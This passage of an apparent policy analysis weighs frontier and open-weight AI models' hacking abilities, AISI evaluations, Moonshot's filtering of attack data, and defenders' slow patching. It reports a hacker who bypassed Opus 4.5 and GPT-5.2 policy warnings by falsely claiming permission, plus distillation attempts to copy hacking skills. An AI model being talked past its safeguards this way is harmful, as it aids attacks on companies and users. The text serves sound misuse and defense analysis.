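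AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few of them. A model that stalls partway through one may lack hacking skill or may be bad at following a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that the figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

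That warning matters most for estimating Mythos's lead, because in July AISI had no open model to match with it. AISI could match the open model GLM-5.2 with closed models from November and February. Adding the lag of 4 to 7 months to April suggests that an open model would match Mythos between August and November, but only if open models kept improving as fast as the closed ones had.

The Chinese state group GTG-1002 used Claude to run its espionage campaign in September 2025, two months before Opus 4.5 came out. A similar group could probably have used GLM-5.2 for such work in the summer of 2026 without any developer having a record of it.

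### Kimi K3 falls short on the hardest test

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, just before its developer, Moonshot, was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported mixed results. Kimi K3 finished a simulated network attack in at least one attempt, according to TechInformed. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish AISI's simulation, only three months earlier. As in the April tests, the network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

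Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder reports a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. To reach the top level, a model must make the browser's engine run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 did this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best comparison models did it for an average of 20.

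Whether Kimi K3 was "a few months behind" the leading closed models depends on the skill. It could give an intruder useful help in moving through a badly defended network, but a spy service trying to break into well-protected software on an official's phone or laptop would still have gained far more from a leading closed model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven result. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable. Because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, Kimi K3 would have learned a lot about programming from those answers but little about attacks. This is a guess about one company's training data, but if it is right, Anthropic's filters also slowed the spread of hacking skill to people who never had a Claude account.

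### What removing the attack material achieved

Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, as fears about AI hacking grew, the company deliberately weakened the new model's skill at attacks by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

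The filtering doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor. It would have gained 57.5 without the filtering, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason, and a developer can't remove that general ability without ruining the product. A model that understands programs well can work out many attacks it has never read about.

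Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training. To restore the missing knowledge, a group would have to collect attack material and train the model on it. State-linked hackers have such material and can hire engineers, although fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights, would take a lot of computing power. An amateur would find this much harder. Filtering is therefore likely to protect best against the least capable users, though even they can start from the 81% version.

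The predecessor's 33% is close to the 32.2% that Kimi K3 scored on ExploitBench, so Moonshot may have used the same test. If it did, a filtered open model had by October passed the average score of the leading American models in July. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) dates the publication of the weights to 4 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Catching up by then would be slightly sooner than Anthropic expected, since on 2 June it predicted that rivals would do so within 6 to 12 months. These are Moonshot's own figures, and the comparison would be meaningless if the test was different or the conditions were easier.

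### Whether withholding is pointless

In June the analyst Tom Uren argued in Lawfare that progress in open models made the debate about Mythos moot. He drew on the case of a young man in Addis Ababa who had hacked at least 14 companies with two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man carelessly edited his CV on a computer he had broken into, which gave investigators his name. He wrote vague requests, and the models did most of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 raised nine policy warnings and GPT-5.2 raised one, and he got past all of them by claiming to have permission.

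Uren thought the same man could by then have used Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. He concluded that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". But he conceded that attackers could not yet simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign, and that such models mainly helped people who already had expertise.

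Uren's argument is strong for ordinary hacking, because most companies that lose data lose it through known flaws and stolen passwords, and an attacker doesn't need Mythos for either. It applies less to finding and exploiting new flaws in well-protected software, where Kimi K3 was still far behind a month after Uren wrote. Mythos was withheld from the public because of its ability to do this, and state spies are among those who want that ability most.

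AISI holds that the gap gives defenders "preparation time", in which those with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison also accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Both arguments hold even if the lead is temporary, provided defenders use it.

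### How many flaws defenders fixed

By June, defenders at the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May.

Software maintainers had fixed few of the flaws reported to them, at least in the software for which a public count exists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix. Even if all 217 repairs had come in the seven months after April, fixing the rest at that pace would take another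 13 years.

That percentage probably understates the benefit. The list may lag behind the repairs, and it doesn't cover everything that partners found and fixed in their own products. Microsoft, one of those partners, fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). A large company can assign its own engineers to repairs, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who must check each report before they can write a repair. In June, Anthropic had already identified this work as the bottleneck, and it has since announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

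A repair also has to reach the software's users. Hackers who work from updates, like those behind exploit_agent, get a longer list of flaws to try when many repairs come out at once. A defender who waits a month to install a fix may be worse off than before anyone found the flaw.

The benefit also depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws that defenders fix. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that a model like Mythos could find. Defenders fix 100, and attackers who later get a similar model find 50. If both searches are random, only about 5 of the attackers' 50 will already have fixes. If similar models tend to find the same flaws first, the overlap might be 40, leaving the attackers with 10. Even those 10 could be enough, since an attacker sometimes needs only one flaw. Nobody has published the real overlap.

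The evidence supports withholding Mythos as a way to help large software makers, which could repair their own code during the delay. It is much weaker evidence that the delay secured software maintained by volunteers. For that software, more time would help mainly if more people were also available to make repairs.

### What the absence of Mythos from misuse cases shows

Anthropic's September report on misuse covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This was probably Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills. The spies, criminals and missile engineers in the other cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

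Anthropic did not find GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, using Mythos, although the group wanted the best tools available and was skilled at getting them. This fits the view that the restrictions worked. Anthropic also says that safeguards on its newer models have greatly reduced the models' ability to help with harmful hacking.

But attackers had little time to misuse these models. Until June, only selected organisations had permission to use a Mythos-class model. The public could use Fable 5 for a few days before the export order and for two months after it, or about nine weeks of the period. Many of the operations had started earlier, with models already good enough for them. Anthropic also selected the cases it published, and these would not include a user who hid a harmful purpose well. The forum users who reportedly reached Mythos Preview don't appear either, perhaps because they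 did nothing harmful with it. A lack of misuse cases therefore doesn't mean that only approved people used the model.

The cases also cannot show what the Russian group would have achieved with Mythos. Its thefts succeeded with Claude models that Anthropic already considered safe to sell.
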